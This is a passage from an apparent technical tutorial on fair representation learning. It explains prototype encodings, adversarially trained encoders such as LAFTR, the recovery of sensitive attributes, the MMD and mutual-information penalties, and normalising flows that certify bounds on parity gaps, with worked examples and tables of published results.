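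The owner could avoid randomness by assigning each person wholly to one prototype, but then there may be no sensible way to make the averages match. For the 400 applicants, the only option that looks useful puts group 0's northerners with group 1's southerners, so one prototype holds 75% of each group and the other holds 25% of each. A lender who approves everyone in the larger prototype agrees with only half of the records.

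Zemel and colleagues define the encoding as a random assignment of each person to a prototype, and their argument that it hides the person's group applies to the prototype drawn. But when they tested reusing the encoding, they gave the new model the weights, and the software in AIF360 does the same. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, found that the software returns identical continuous values each time, with no random draw, and that their automated models could still recover the sensitive attribute from those values. An owner who relies on the proof that every vendor's model will satisfy parity would therefore have to add the random draw.

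### The experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets.

| Dataset | People | Label to predict | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital that year | Age over 65 |

They compared it with ordinary logistic regression, with four variants of Kamiran and Calders's relabelling that use naive Bayes, and with a logistic regression by Kamishima and colleagues that penalises dependence on the sensitive attribute during training. In their own method, they fixed the weight on reconstruction at 0.01 and tried weights from 0.1 to 10 on prediction and parity, as well as zero on parity.

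"Learning Fair Representations" chose the settings on validation data, either by minimising discrimination (the difference between the groups' average predictions) or by maximising accuracy minus discrimination. Under both rules, the prototypes had very low discrimination and fairly high accuracy on the test data. Relabelling did well on Adult but much worse on the larger Health data. The penalised regression was more consistent but did not match the prototypes overall.

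These selection rules can favour models that make the same prediction for everyone. On Adult, a model that always predicts a low income is about 76% accurate and has no discrimination. On Health, Louizos and colleagues report that 15% of patients were admitted to hospital, so a model that never predicts admission is 85% accurate. Every classifier in their own tests on Health seemed to do this. The accuracy figures for this dataset are therefore weak evidence that an encoding has kept useful information.

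The same caution applies to the test of individual fairness. Zemel and colleagues compared each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the data, and their method was the most consistent on all three datasets. They suggest this is because the reconstruction loss preserves information about each person. But a model that gives everyone the same prediction would get a perfect score. For this test, Zemel and colleagues used the models with the least discrimination, whose predictions may also vary the least.

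It is also unclear whether their discrimination results measure average scores or yes-or-no decisions. Their formula uses ŷ, which they defined as a probability, but they describe the result as a difference in the proportion of positive classifications. Louizos and colleagues give a separate formula for each and attribute the yes-or-no version to the 2013 paper. If that attribution is right, the low discrimination means the cut-off did little harm in these tests, though the proof does not rule out harm elsewhere.

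To test how well the encoding hides the group, Zemel and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the sensitive attribute from the weights. Its accuracy was much closer to 50% than that of a linear model trained on the original features. However, a linear model, like the parity loss, can miss group differences that do not affect the average weights. If the average weights match, the model's average score is the same in both groups. Its accuracy, measured on the scores, then cannot exceed the share of the larger group, however much the individual weights reveal. Louizos and colleagues used a random forest, which does not have this limitation, and this probably explains why they found a leak on Adult.

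Zemel and colleagues also measured the difference between the groups' average weights on each prototype. The largest difference on the Adult test data was 0.0027, and the other datasets gave similar results. According to University of Waterloo lecture slides titled *Learning Fair Representation*, the paper's supplement tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes and found that more prototypes gave better accuracy but worse fairness. For drawn prototypes, a maximum difference of 0.0027 is a strong result, because no vendor's rule could have a parity gap above about 1.4 percentage points on the people in the Adult test data with ten prototypes, or about 4 points with thirty. If a vendor instead receives the weights and applies a cut-off, that difference sets no useful limit on the gap.

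### Reusing the encoding for another task

The arrangement is most valuable if one encoding can serve many vendors. Zemel and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset by removing age from the features and training the encoder with sex as the sensitive attribute and income as the label. They then trained one linear model to predict age from the weights and another to predict it from the original features. Using the weights reduced accuracy by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%.

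This is good evidence that the encoding keeps information beyond the label used in training. It is weaker evidence of fairness for an arbitrary vendor, because the experiment used a linear model, for which the proof already guarantees equal average predictions. A decision tree, which applies cut-offs to the weights, would have been a harder test. The experiment also covers only one new task on one dataset.

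### Difficulties in training

The objective is not convex, so training can end in a local minimum, and the result may depend on the starting point. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, found the method sensitive to its settings and initialisation, and said that it could often get stuck during training. They obtained good results after trying 100 random settings on each of five splits of the data. An owner who trains the encoder once may therefore publish a poor encoding, and two owners with the same data and goals may publish quite different ones.

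Ease of training was one reason for using prototypes. Pitassi and Zemel describe an initial formulation in which the encoder had to help one model predict the label while preventing another from guessing the group. Alternating between these aims was unstable, so they turned to discrete prototypes, a simpler version they could optimise. Edwards and Storkey returned to the earlier idea, training neural encoders against an adversary.

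## Adversarially learned representations

Zemel and colleagues' parity loss compares only the groups' average weights, so it misses any other difference between their encodings. Edwards and Storkey replaced this fixed comparison with an adversary, a neural network that learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation. If an unexpected combination of numbers reveals the group, the adversary can learn to detect it, and the encoder then learns to remove it. The encoder also has more freedom because the representation can be any list of numbers, rather than weights on a few prototypes.

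### Four networks and one loss

The encoder turns a person's features X into a representation Z. From Z, a decoder reconstructs X, a predictor estimates the label Y, and the adversary estimates the group A. The four networks share one loss:

L = α · C + β · D + γ · E

C is the decoder's average squared error. E is the predictor's log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the predictor gives to a person's true label. D measures the adversary's success as the average of log q, where q is the probability that the adversary gives to a person's true group. An adversary that is always certain and correct has a D of zero, and one that always gives the true group a 50% chance has a D of about −0.69. Training adjusts the parameters of the encoder, decoder and predictor to lower L, and those of the adversary to raise it.

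The data owner chooses the three weights. Setting α to zero makes sense if nobody will reuse the representation for another task, and setting γ to zero makes sense if there is no particular task. At least one of α and γ must be positive, because otherwise the encoder can beat every adversary by giving everyone the same Z.

Ideally, the adversary would relearn its best guess after every small change to the encoder, but this would take far too long. Instead, Edwards and Storkey alternate between training the adversary for one step on a small batch of records and training the other three networks for one step on the next batch. They describe this as a heuristic and have no proof that training reaches the ideal solution, a point from which neither side would move.

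They compared their method with the prototypes on Adult and on the records of about 100,000 US hospital patients, where the task was to predict readmission and the sensitive attribute was whether a patient was white. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap, for values of t from 0 to 3. The adversarial method scored higher at every t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on the hospital data. However, they measured the gap only in the decisions of the predictor trained alongside the encoder, so the comparison gives little evidence about the gap in a vendor's own model.

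### Keeping the two sides in balance

Edwards and Storkey found that the adversary can be too strong as well as too weak. With the log-loss, the gradient each person's record contributes to the encoder's training is roughly proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the adversary assigns to the person's true group. This is 0.5 when the adversary is guessing at random but only 0.01 when it assigns 99% probability to the right group. An adversary that is nearly always right therefore provides little gradient for training the encoder. A weak adversary pushes the encoder to remove clues that hardly matter and leave better ones in place. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below 60%.

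Training may never converge, even when the encoder and adversary are evenly matched. Suppose the encoder gives everyone in group 1 the value u and everyone in group 0 the value −u. The adversary has a single parameter v, which is positive if it predicts group 1 from high values, and its success is measured by u · v. In each round, the adversary raises v by a tenth of u, and the encoder lowers u by a tenth of v.

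If training starts from u = 1 and v = 0, u reaches zero after about 16 rounds. The groups then have identical encodings, but v is about 1, so the encoder keeps moving and the groups swap sides. After about 31 rounds, u is about −1 and v is about zero. The adversary is guessing at random, yet the groups are as far apart as at the start. An owner who stopped training at this point would publish a representation that reveals everyone's group.

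*BLIND* (2022), which presents a way to reduce bias without demographic labels, describes early attempts at adversarial training as "highly unstable and impractical".

### A score that weighs the groups equally

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, kept the four networks but changed the adversary's score. During training, the predictor stands in for an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accuracy, and the adversary stands in for a hostile vendor, who sets out to discriminate. If even a hostile vendor can't treat the groups differently, an indifferent one won't do so by accident.

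In their method, LAFTR, the adversary's score for parity is:

share of group 0 guessed correctly + share of group 1 guessed correctly − 1

The score equals one minus twice the balanced error rate that Feldman and colleagues used, so a blind guess scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. It weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes.

The log-loss, also known as cross-entropy, gives every person the same importance, so a large group can drown out a small one. Madras and colleagues illustrate this with a representation that is a single digit. Scaled up to 1,000 people, their example looks like this:

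| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Share in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 920 | 30 | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 30 | 20 | 40% |

The adversary with the lowest log-loss assigns each person a probability of either 3% or 40% of being in group 1. Both are below one half, so it predicts group 0 for everyone and scores zero. But a vendor who approves only people with Z = 0 accepts 97% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, a gap of 37 points. An adversary using the group-normalised score would predict the group from Z, be right for 97% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and score 0.37.

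The example slightly overstates the problem, because the encoder's training uses the adversary's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no guesses. Using Z lowers the adversary's log-loss from 0.199 to 0.167, so training would still push the encoder to remove the difference, but only weakly for such a large gap. The owner also could not infer the size of the gap from the loss. However, the group-normalised score can be difficult to optimise with gradients, as Madras and colleagues warn.

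### Why the best adversary's score limits every vendor

As before, we can treat a vendor's decisions as guesses about the group. Here we reverse them, so an approval (1) becomes a guess of group 0 and a refusal (0) becomes a guess of group 1. If a vendor approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, these guesses are right for 60% of each group. This adversary scores 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the vendor's parity gap.

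The same works for any approval rates, except that the decisions need no reversal if group 1 has the higher rate. So for every vendor there is an adversary whose score equals that vendor's gap, and the best adversary must score at least as high:

parity gap of any vendor ≤ score of the best adversary

This is the earlier bound based on the balanced error rate, now built into the encoder's training. Unlike equal average prototype weights, it covers decisions made by applying a cut-off and rules that deliberately discriminate. Edwards and Storkey had proved a similar bound, but they trained with log-loss, which only approximates the quantity in their bound.

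For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the label Y. Its score is the sum of its accuracies on the four combinations of group and label, minus 2. The vendor's unfairness is now the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. The adversary can match this value by keeping or reversing the vendor's decisions separately for each label.

For the rule that approves every northerner, reversing its decisions identifies the group correctly for 87.5% of group 0 and 56.25% of group 1 among the applicants whom the lender originally approved. Among those it refused, the shares are 56.25% and 87.5%. The four shares add up to 2.875, so the adversary scores 0.875, which is the sum of the rule's two gaps of 43.75 points each. For equal opportunity, the owner keeps only the two terms for the label that matters.

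In these proofs, the adversary needs only the vendor's decisions, the groups and, for equalised odds, the labels. But to protect against other vendors' rules, an owner has to give the adversary Z. An adversary given only the predictor's decisions, as in a 2018 method by Zhang and colleagues, can detect only the gap in those decisions, so it works like an ordinary penalty on the predictor's unfairness.

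### Income and medical records

Madras and colleagues first tested LAFTR on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained an encoder, froze it and discarded the other networks. They then trained a new classifier, with no fairness requirement, on the encodings of fresh records. This test imitates a vendor who is indifferent to fairness better than Edwards and Storkey's does.

Madras and colleagues plotted accuracy against unfairness for encoders trained for parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity. When the gaps were small, the encoder trained for a given definition usually had the best accuracy for that definition, and the group-normalised score did better on parity than cross-entropy. At larger gaps the ranking was less consistent, which they attribute to unstable training. Each point on the curves is a median of seven runs, and the curves keep only the best points from a range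 of fairness weights, so an owner who trains a single encoder could easily do worse.

The second test was whether one encoder could serve many tasks. Using the Heritage Health records of over 60,000 patients, Madras and colleagues trained an encoder for equalised odds, with being over 70 as the sensitive attribute. The label was whether a patient had a positive Charlson index, a measure of the risk of death within the next several years. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the encodings to predict whether a patient had made an insurance claim for each of ten common types of condition.

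LAFTR gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks, and its accuracy was slightly lower than the other encoders'. The table shows three of those seven tasks and all three exceptions. Each figure is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, so the worst possible value is 2.

| Condition | Original data | Encoder with no fairness aim | Encoder with a fairness penalty | Adversary sees only decisions | LAFTR |
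|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.199 |
| Respiratory | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.223 | 0.091 | 0.051 |
| Heart | 0.217 | 0.213 | 0.171 | 0.206 | 0.095 |
| Metabolic | 0.510 | 0.579 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.439 |
| Skin and autoimmune | 0.324 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.155 |
| Infections | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.044 |

Madras and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% over the original data, but their figures for the individual tasks imply about 40%. Even LAFTR, the fairest option, left differences in error rates that averaged 22 percentage points for metabolic disease.

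The bound does not cover these tasks, because the adversary was trained with the Charlson label and not the new ones. Hiding age among patients with the same Charlson label doesn't guarantee that it stays hidden among patients with the same metabolic diagnosis. The parity bound doesn't have this limitation, since it involves no label. The results are therefore encouraging evidence about ten related medical tasks. A later section covers the proof that no representation is safe for every task.

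Madras and colleagues also trained a fresh network to guess patients' age group from the representation. It was right for 76.1% of patients, compared with 78.4% to 78.7% for the other encoders. Always naming the larger group would be right for about 74%. The result looks close to chance, but plain accuracy has the same weakness on unbalanced groups as cross-entropy. An accuracy of 76.1% could mean a group-normalised score from about 0.08 to 0.68, depending on how the correct guesses are split between the groups. A vendor who used this network's guesses as decisions would produce a parity gap of at least 8 points. However, this LAFTR encoder was trained for equalised odds, which allows Z to reveal age to the extent that the Charlson index does.

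### How the adversary's data decide what kind of fairness results

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, trained the adversary on a separate set of records from the predictor. They did this because a company often doesn't know its users' race or age and may be able to find out for only a small sample. Their encoder also doesn't need a new person's group as an input, whereas LAFTR's encoder received it in the experiments.

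Gradient reversal trains the encoder and the adversary at the same time. The adversary learns to predict the protected attribute in the usual way, but its gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder. Each training step therefore improves the adversary's predictions while changing the encoder to make the attribute harder to predict.

On the Adult dataset, training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women gave more consistent results over ten runs than training it on the dataset's natural mix, which is 67% men. It also improved fairness much more, but reduced accuracy more. This fits the single-digit example above. With equal numbers from each group, the adversary with the lowest log-loss would give people a 38% or a 93% chance of being in group 1. It would therefore guess the group from Z and reveal the 37-point gap, even without the group-normalised score.

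In most cases, training the adversary on just 500 records, or 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on fairness. Without an adversary, the model had an accuracy of 82.3% and a parity gap of 19.1 points.

The labels of the records the adversary trains on also matter. If they include both positive and negative labels, the encoder learns to hide everyone's group membership, which leads to parity. If the adversary trains only on people with positive labels, the encoder has to hide group membership only among them, which leads to equal opportunity. Training only on people with negative labels equalises false positive rates. In the experiments, an adversary trained only on high earners did most to equalise the treatment of high earners, and one trained only on low earners did the same for low earners. Training on both improved all the measures.

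Training the adversary on people with both labels can fail to produce parity if the sample is balanced by label as well as by group. Suppose the owner of the 400 loan applicants' records trains the adversary on 80 people from each combination of group and label. Half of each group in this sample has a positive label, so if the encoder passes on only the label, the adversary can do no better than chance at predicting the group. But among the real applicants, a vendor who follows that label approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. An owner who wants parity can equalise the sizes of the groups but must keep each group's real base rate.

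### The best adversary and the one in training

LAFTR's bound holds for the best possible adversary, but the owner has only the trained one, and a vendor's gap can exceed that adversary's score. If the trained adversary scores 0.02 but a better one would score 0.2, some vendor can still approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other. In the LAFTR experiments, the adversary was a network with one hidden layer of 8 or 20 units, which a vendor could easily outdo. Chouldechova and Roth warned of this risk from users with more powerful models.

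An encoder can also defeat an adversary without removing any information about group membership. Suppose it encodes northerners in group 0 as 0.500 and northerners in group 1 as 0.501. A network whose output changes smoothly may give nearly the same output for both values, but a decision tree can separate the groups perfectly with a cut-off between them.

Cerrato and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If every layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs and adds no randomness, the representation contains exactly as much information about the group as the original features. Training can make this information harder to extract but can't remove it. The theorem assumes infinite precision, and it doesn't apply to an encoder that rounds its outputs coarsely, adds noise, or uses activation functions such as ReLU, which turns all negative inputs into zero. Such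 an encoder can still retain the information. When Cerrato and colleagues tried ReLU in an adversarial method, it did not remove the information consistently.

### Recovering the attribute from text

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic information from text encodings. They trained encoders on tweets for two tasks: predicting whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, and predicting whether it mentioned another user. They trained the adversary to predict the race, gender or age group of the tweet's author. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", to predict the same attribute from the encodings.

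The data contained equal numbers of each combination of label and group, so a blind guess would be right 50% of the time. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50% for most of the training and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The attacker reached 56.0%, although it had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was 59.7%.

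| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, without / with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

Because the groups are equal in size, these accuracies convert directly into parity gaps. A vendor who used the attacker's predictions as decisions would have a gap of 12 points in the first row and 26 in the second. For gender and age, adversarial training removed only a small part of the information the attacker could recover. Race is unusually hard to remove because an earlier model had inferred it from the author's location and the words in the tweet, so the text was bound to predict it well.

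Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways of strengthening the adversary. With sentiment as the main task, using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Multiplying the adversary's influence by five also reduced sentiment prediction to chance. Larger adversaries helped in some experiments but not in others. When they changed the data so that race and sentiment were correlated, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% if the encoder had been trained against the standard adversary and 63.8% to 69.4% if it had been trained against larger ones.

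The cause of the leak is not entirely clear. Attackers succeeded even on the tweets used to train the encoder, which is evidence against overfitting, where the encoder learns to hide race only in those tweets. Cycling, as in the example with u and v, could explain why an attacker succeeded while the adversary was at chance. However, restarting the adversary at intervals, which should help if it has fallen behind the encoder, brought no further improvement. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words may be partly responsible, because they appear too seldom for the encoder to learn to neutralise them. In support of this, words from tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly were rarer than words from tweets on which they disagreed.

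Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) challenged part of this evidence in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They found that the attacker for the mentions task did poorly on new tweets, whether from the same source or elsewhere, so it had relied on patterns specific to one sample. An attacker on the original encoder, which was trained without an adversary, didn't generalise either.

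This is a serious objection to the mentions results. A vendor can't discriminate against new customers using a pattern that doesn't hold for them. But if an attacker couldn't reliably recover the attribute even without adversarial training, the task can't show that adversarial training works. The objection doesn't undermine the sentiment experiment, where the attacker did better on unseen tweets than on the original ones.

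### Recovery from tables and X-rays

Later tests used stronger attackers and other kinds of data. Cerrato and colleagues tested representations from eight methods on six datasets using automated machine learning, which searches through many types of model and settings. The adversarial method had the best balance of accuracy and fair decisions on COMPAS, but the automated models could still recover the sensitive attribute from its representations. Cerrato and colleagues explain that a weak classifier can look fair because it predicts poorly. When group and label are correlated, a model that misses much of the pattern in the labels also misses much of the difference between the groups. Fair decisions by the owner's predictor are therefore poor evidence that a representation is safe to publish.

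In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried to hide patients' sex with gradient reversal in models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. They tested eight adversary strengths, each with five random starting points. For edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, new classifiers still recovered sex with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The diagnoses had a parity gap of only about 7 points, so checking them alone would have given little hint that sex was still recoverable.

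Adversaries can work better than this. In a smaller exploratory comparison on the same task, Parikh and colleagues trained several adversaries together. At the strongest setting, later classifiers did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.52. The AUC for diagnosis was between 0.812 and 0.828 across the three settings they tried, compared with 0.840 for an ordinary model. But they trained only once at each setting, and the strongest setting met their criterion on the test data but not on the development data.

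### Whether recovery matters

Parikh and colleagues argue that being able to recover a group from a representation doesn't make a model unfair. If a disease is more common in men, a representation that contains only signs of the disease will still reveal something about sex. Among the 400 loan applicants, guessing the group from the lender's decision alone is correct 60% of the time. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that removing information about the group can't be both effective and harmless to performance when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

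How much this excuses a leak depends on what the owner has promised. An owner who promises parity whatever the vendor does must hide group membership completely, and breaks that promise if an attacker can reliably recover it. If the owner promises equalised odds, the test is whether an attacker can tell the groups apart among people with the same label.

Some of the representations above fail this easier test too. Elazar and Goldberg's tweets had equal numbers of each group within each label, so attackers could not use the label to infer the group. Parikh and colleagues trained an adversary to hide sex among patients with the same diagnosis, but classifiers trained afterwards recovered sex with an AUC of 0.940 among patients with edema and 0.955 among those without.

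Elazar and Goldberg recommend that owners never rely on the adversary's accuracy and always train a separate attacker, preferably testing it on unseen data. This catches many bad encoders, but if that attacker fails, a different one might still succeed. Later methods replace the adversary with kernel penalties, which compare the groups' distributions directly, or restrict the encoder so that the owner can calculate a limit on how well any attacker could do.

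## From kernel penalties to certified bounds on unfairness

The earliest alternatives to adversarial training only penalise differences between the groups' representations. Later ones let the data owner publish an upper bound on the parity gap of any model a vendor trains on the representations.

### The variational fair autoencoder

The variational fair autoencoder, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2015, is based on a simple model of how records arise. Each person has a group A and hidden characteristics Z, which together produce the features X. Z follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of A. If this model were true and the owner could recover Z from X and A, Z would describe the person without revealing the group.

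The encoder does this working backwards approximately. For each person it outputs a normal distribution q(z | x, a), and the person's Z is a random draw from it. A decoder then reconstructs X from Z and A. Training maximises the average over all people of:

E[log p(x | z, a)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The decoder receives the group separately, so storing the group in Z brings no benefit. The second term penalises differences between each person's distribution and the standard normal p(z), so the encoder tends to leave out information that the decoder doesn't need from Z.

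This can go wrong if the label is correlated with the group. Louizos and colleagues warn that an encoder trained without labels may then produce a representation that is useless for predicting them. They therefore extend the model so that the label and a second hidden variable together produce Z, and they train a predictor alongside the encoder. But information about the label is also information about the group, so some information about the group can leak back into Z. The independence of Z and the group is only an assumption about how the records arose, and the encoder's output need not satisfy it.

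To reduce the leak, they add a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for two identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones:

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ ‖z − z′‖²)

MMD = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 · (average k between the groups)

If both groups have the same distribution, people are as similar between groups as within them, and the MMD is zero. With this kernel and unlimited data, an MMD of zero also means that the distributions are identical. Comparing every pair of people is slow, so Louizos and colleagues approximate the MMD by comparing the groups' averages on 500 random cosine functions of Z.

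The MMD detects differences that the prototype method's parity loss misses. In the earlier example, the weights are all 0.6 in one group and split evenly between 1.0 and 0.2 in the other. The parity loss is zero because both groups average 0.6, but the MMD with γ = 10 is 1.10, out of a maximum of 2.

However, a small MMD does not guarantee a small parity gap. If one group is encoded as 0.500 and the other as 0.501, the MMD is only 0.00002, yet a simple cut-off can separate them. Random noise in the encoder limits the gap. With a standard deviation of 0.1, no rule can have a gap above 0.4 percentage points between these two groups. But the encoder learns its noise level during training, and the MMD does not give the owner an upper bound on the gap a vendor could produce.

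### Penalising mutual information

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, penalise the mutual information I(Z; A), the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero only if Z and A are independent. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, H, which for a yes-or-no fact with probability p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), measured in nats.

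The information that Z carries about X and A together can be split in two ways:

I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; A | X)

I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Moyer and colleagues' encoder sees only X, and any noise it adds is unrelated to A. For someone who already knows X, Z therefore adds nothing about A, so I(Z; A | X) is zero. Equating the two lines gives:

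I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A)

Suppose Z copies the region of the 400 loan applicants. Half of them live in each region, so I(Z; X) is 0.693 nats. Within each group the split is 75% to 25%, so I(Z; X | A) is 0.562. The difference, 0.131 nats, is what region reveals about the group. The derivation fails for encoders that also receive A, such as the variational fair autoencoder's, because Z can then reveal the group even to someone who knows X. Moyer and colleagues' encoder does not receive A, so the owner needs to know people's groups only during training.

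To make I(Z; A) trainable, they rewrite the last term as H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A). The second part is the uncertainty about a record that remains once Z and the group are known. No decoder can reconstruct X from Z and A with an average log-loss below this, so if R is a decoder's loss:

I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; X) − H(X | A) + R

H(X | A) is a fixed property of the data, so the owner can ignore it and minimise I(Z; X) + R along with the task loss. Moyer and colleagues estimate I(Z; X) by comparing each person's distribution of Z with those of the others in the same batch. Minimising I(Z; X) compresses Z, while minimising R preserves what the decoder needs to rebuild the record. Because the decoder already has the group, the encoder can drop information about the group with the least harm to reconstruction.

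If the owner ignores H(X | A), they no longer know how much information about the group is left in Z. In the example, with a perfect decoder, the minimised quantity is 0.693 nats, while the true I(Z; A) is 0.131 nats. H(X | A) is hard to estimate for records with many features, so the owner can see the minimised quantity falling but not how close I(Z; A) is to zero.

Moyer and colleagues compared their method with the variational fair autoencoder and with an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues. They trained a new classifier, the attacker, to recover age on German Credit and sex on Adult.

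| Method | German Credit: attacker / task accuracy | Adult: attacker / task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most common answer | 72.5% / 69.5% | 67.5% / 75.2% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 71.7% / 72.0% | 88.2% / 84.2% |
| Adversarial training | 81.1% / 69.5% | 88.8% / 83.1% |
| Mutual information penalty | 69.8% / 71.0% | 77.6% / 84.2% |

On Adult, the mutual information penalty hid sex much better than the variational fair autoencoder did, with the same task accuracy. But the attacker was still ten points more accurate than always guessing the larger group. A vendor who used the attacker's guesses as decisions would have a parity gap of at least 31 points, compared with at least 64 points for the variational fair autoencoder. The German Credit results are harder to interpret because the dataset has only 1,000 people and most of the accuracies are close to that of a constant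 guess.

### From mutual information to a parity gap

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, supplied the missing link between information and unfairness. They proved that, if a vendor's decisions use only Z and have a parity gap of Δ, then:

ψ(Δ) ≤ I(Z; A)

The function ψ rises with Δ, so limiting the mutual information limits the gap for every possible vendor. For small gaps, ψ(Δ) is about π(1 − π)Δ²/2, where π is the share of people in group 1. With groups of equal size, guaranteeing a gap of at most 20 points therefore requires an I(Z; A) of at most about 0.005 nats.

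This is much stricter than necessary. When Z copies the loan applicants' region, I(Z; A) is 0.131 nats, but ψ is only 0.127 even for a gap of 100 points, so the theorem doesn't rule out any gap. The largest gap any vendor can produce from region is 50 points. The bound is loose mainly because of ψ, since Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a bound of exactly 50 points for the same 0.131 nats when the groups are equal in size.

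*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar slack in Gupta and colleagues' results. In one case, the gap was about 15 points when the mutual information was about 0.035 nats. To guarantee a gap of at most 15 points through ψ, the owner would have had to reduce the mutual information to 0.0025 nats, one-fourteenth as much.

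Gupta and colleagues also replaced Moyer and colleagues' decoder with a contrastive estimate. A network receives a person's representation Z and several records from that person's group, including their own, and scores how well each record matches Z. The better it identifies the person's own record, the more information Z must contain about them beyond their group. This gives a lower bound on I(Z; X | A), and therefore an upper bound on I(Z; A), without modelling every feature.

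For the prediction task, their other change is to reward only I(Z; Y | A), the information in Z about the label that the group does not already supply. When label and group are correlated, rewarding all of Z's information about the label conflicts with penalising its information about the group. They tested the method on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on the records of about 51,000 Heritage Health patients, with age in nine categories. They report that, at a given parity gap, their representations kept more useful information than those of earlier adversarial and information-theoretic methods.

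The theorem applies to the true mutual information, but an owner has only an estimate. Luo and colleagues point out that the contrastive estimate reuses records for its comparisons, so its samples are not independent. They found that it tends to overestimate I(Z; X | A) and so underestimate I(Z; A), which makes the certified limit on the gap too low. Overfitting adds to the problem, because the encoder has learned to make the estimate small for the people in the training data. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, several methods met a limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

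In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) require a practical certificate to hold with a stated probability for the owner's finite dataset, whatever distribution the people come from and whatever model the vendor trains. They also require the bound to be below 100 points on real data, since a higher bound rules nothing out.

### Fair normalising flows

An owner who knows the probability density of Z for each group can calculate the best adversary's score, and from it the largest parity gap any vendor can produce. At each value of Z, that adversary predicts the group for which the value is more likely. The densities are intractable with an ordinary neural encoder because many different records can lead to the same Z.

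Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, use encoders for which the calculation is possible. A normalising flow is a chain of invertible functions that keeps track of how much each step stretches or squeezes the data. They train one flow for each group. If pₐ is the density of group a's features and fₐ is the group's flow, the density of its representations is:

log pₐ(fₐ⁻¹(z)) + log |det ∂fₐ⁻¹(z)/∂z|

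The first term recovers the original record and evaluates its density, and the second corrects for the stretching. The largest gap has no useful gradient, so training instead minimises the KL divergences between the two groups' representations, which set an upper limit on that gap.

Suppose incomes are normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the mean is $60,000 in group 0 and $40,000 in group 1. If each group's flow subtracts that group's mean and divides by the standard deviation, both groups' representations are standard normal and no adversary can tell them apart. Cerrato and colleagues' theorem that invertible encoders preserve all information about the group does not apply because there are two encoders, so a Z of 1 could come from an income of $70,000 in group 0 or $50,000 in group 1. However, the owner must know every new person's group to choose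 the right flow.

For categorical features, the best encoder matches the most common record in one group with the most common in the other, then the second most common, and so on. For the 400 loan applicants, this gives the same pairing as assigning each person wholly to one prototype. It leaves no gap, but also no useful information about the lender's decisions. Balunović and colleagues address this problem with a second matching, which pairs only records with the same predicted label. The owner can choose between the two matchings at random, with a probability that sets the balance between fairness and accuracy.

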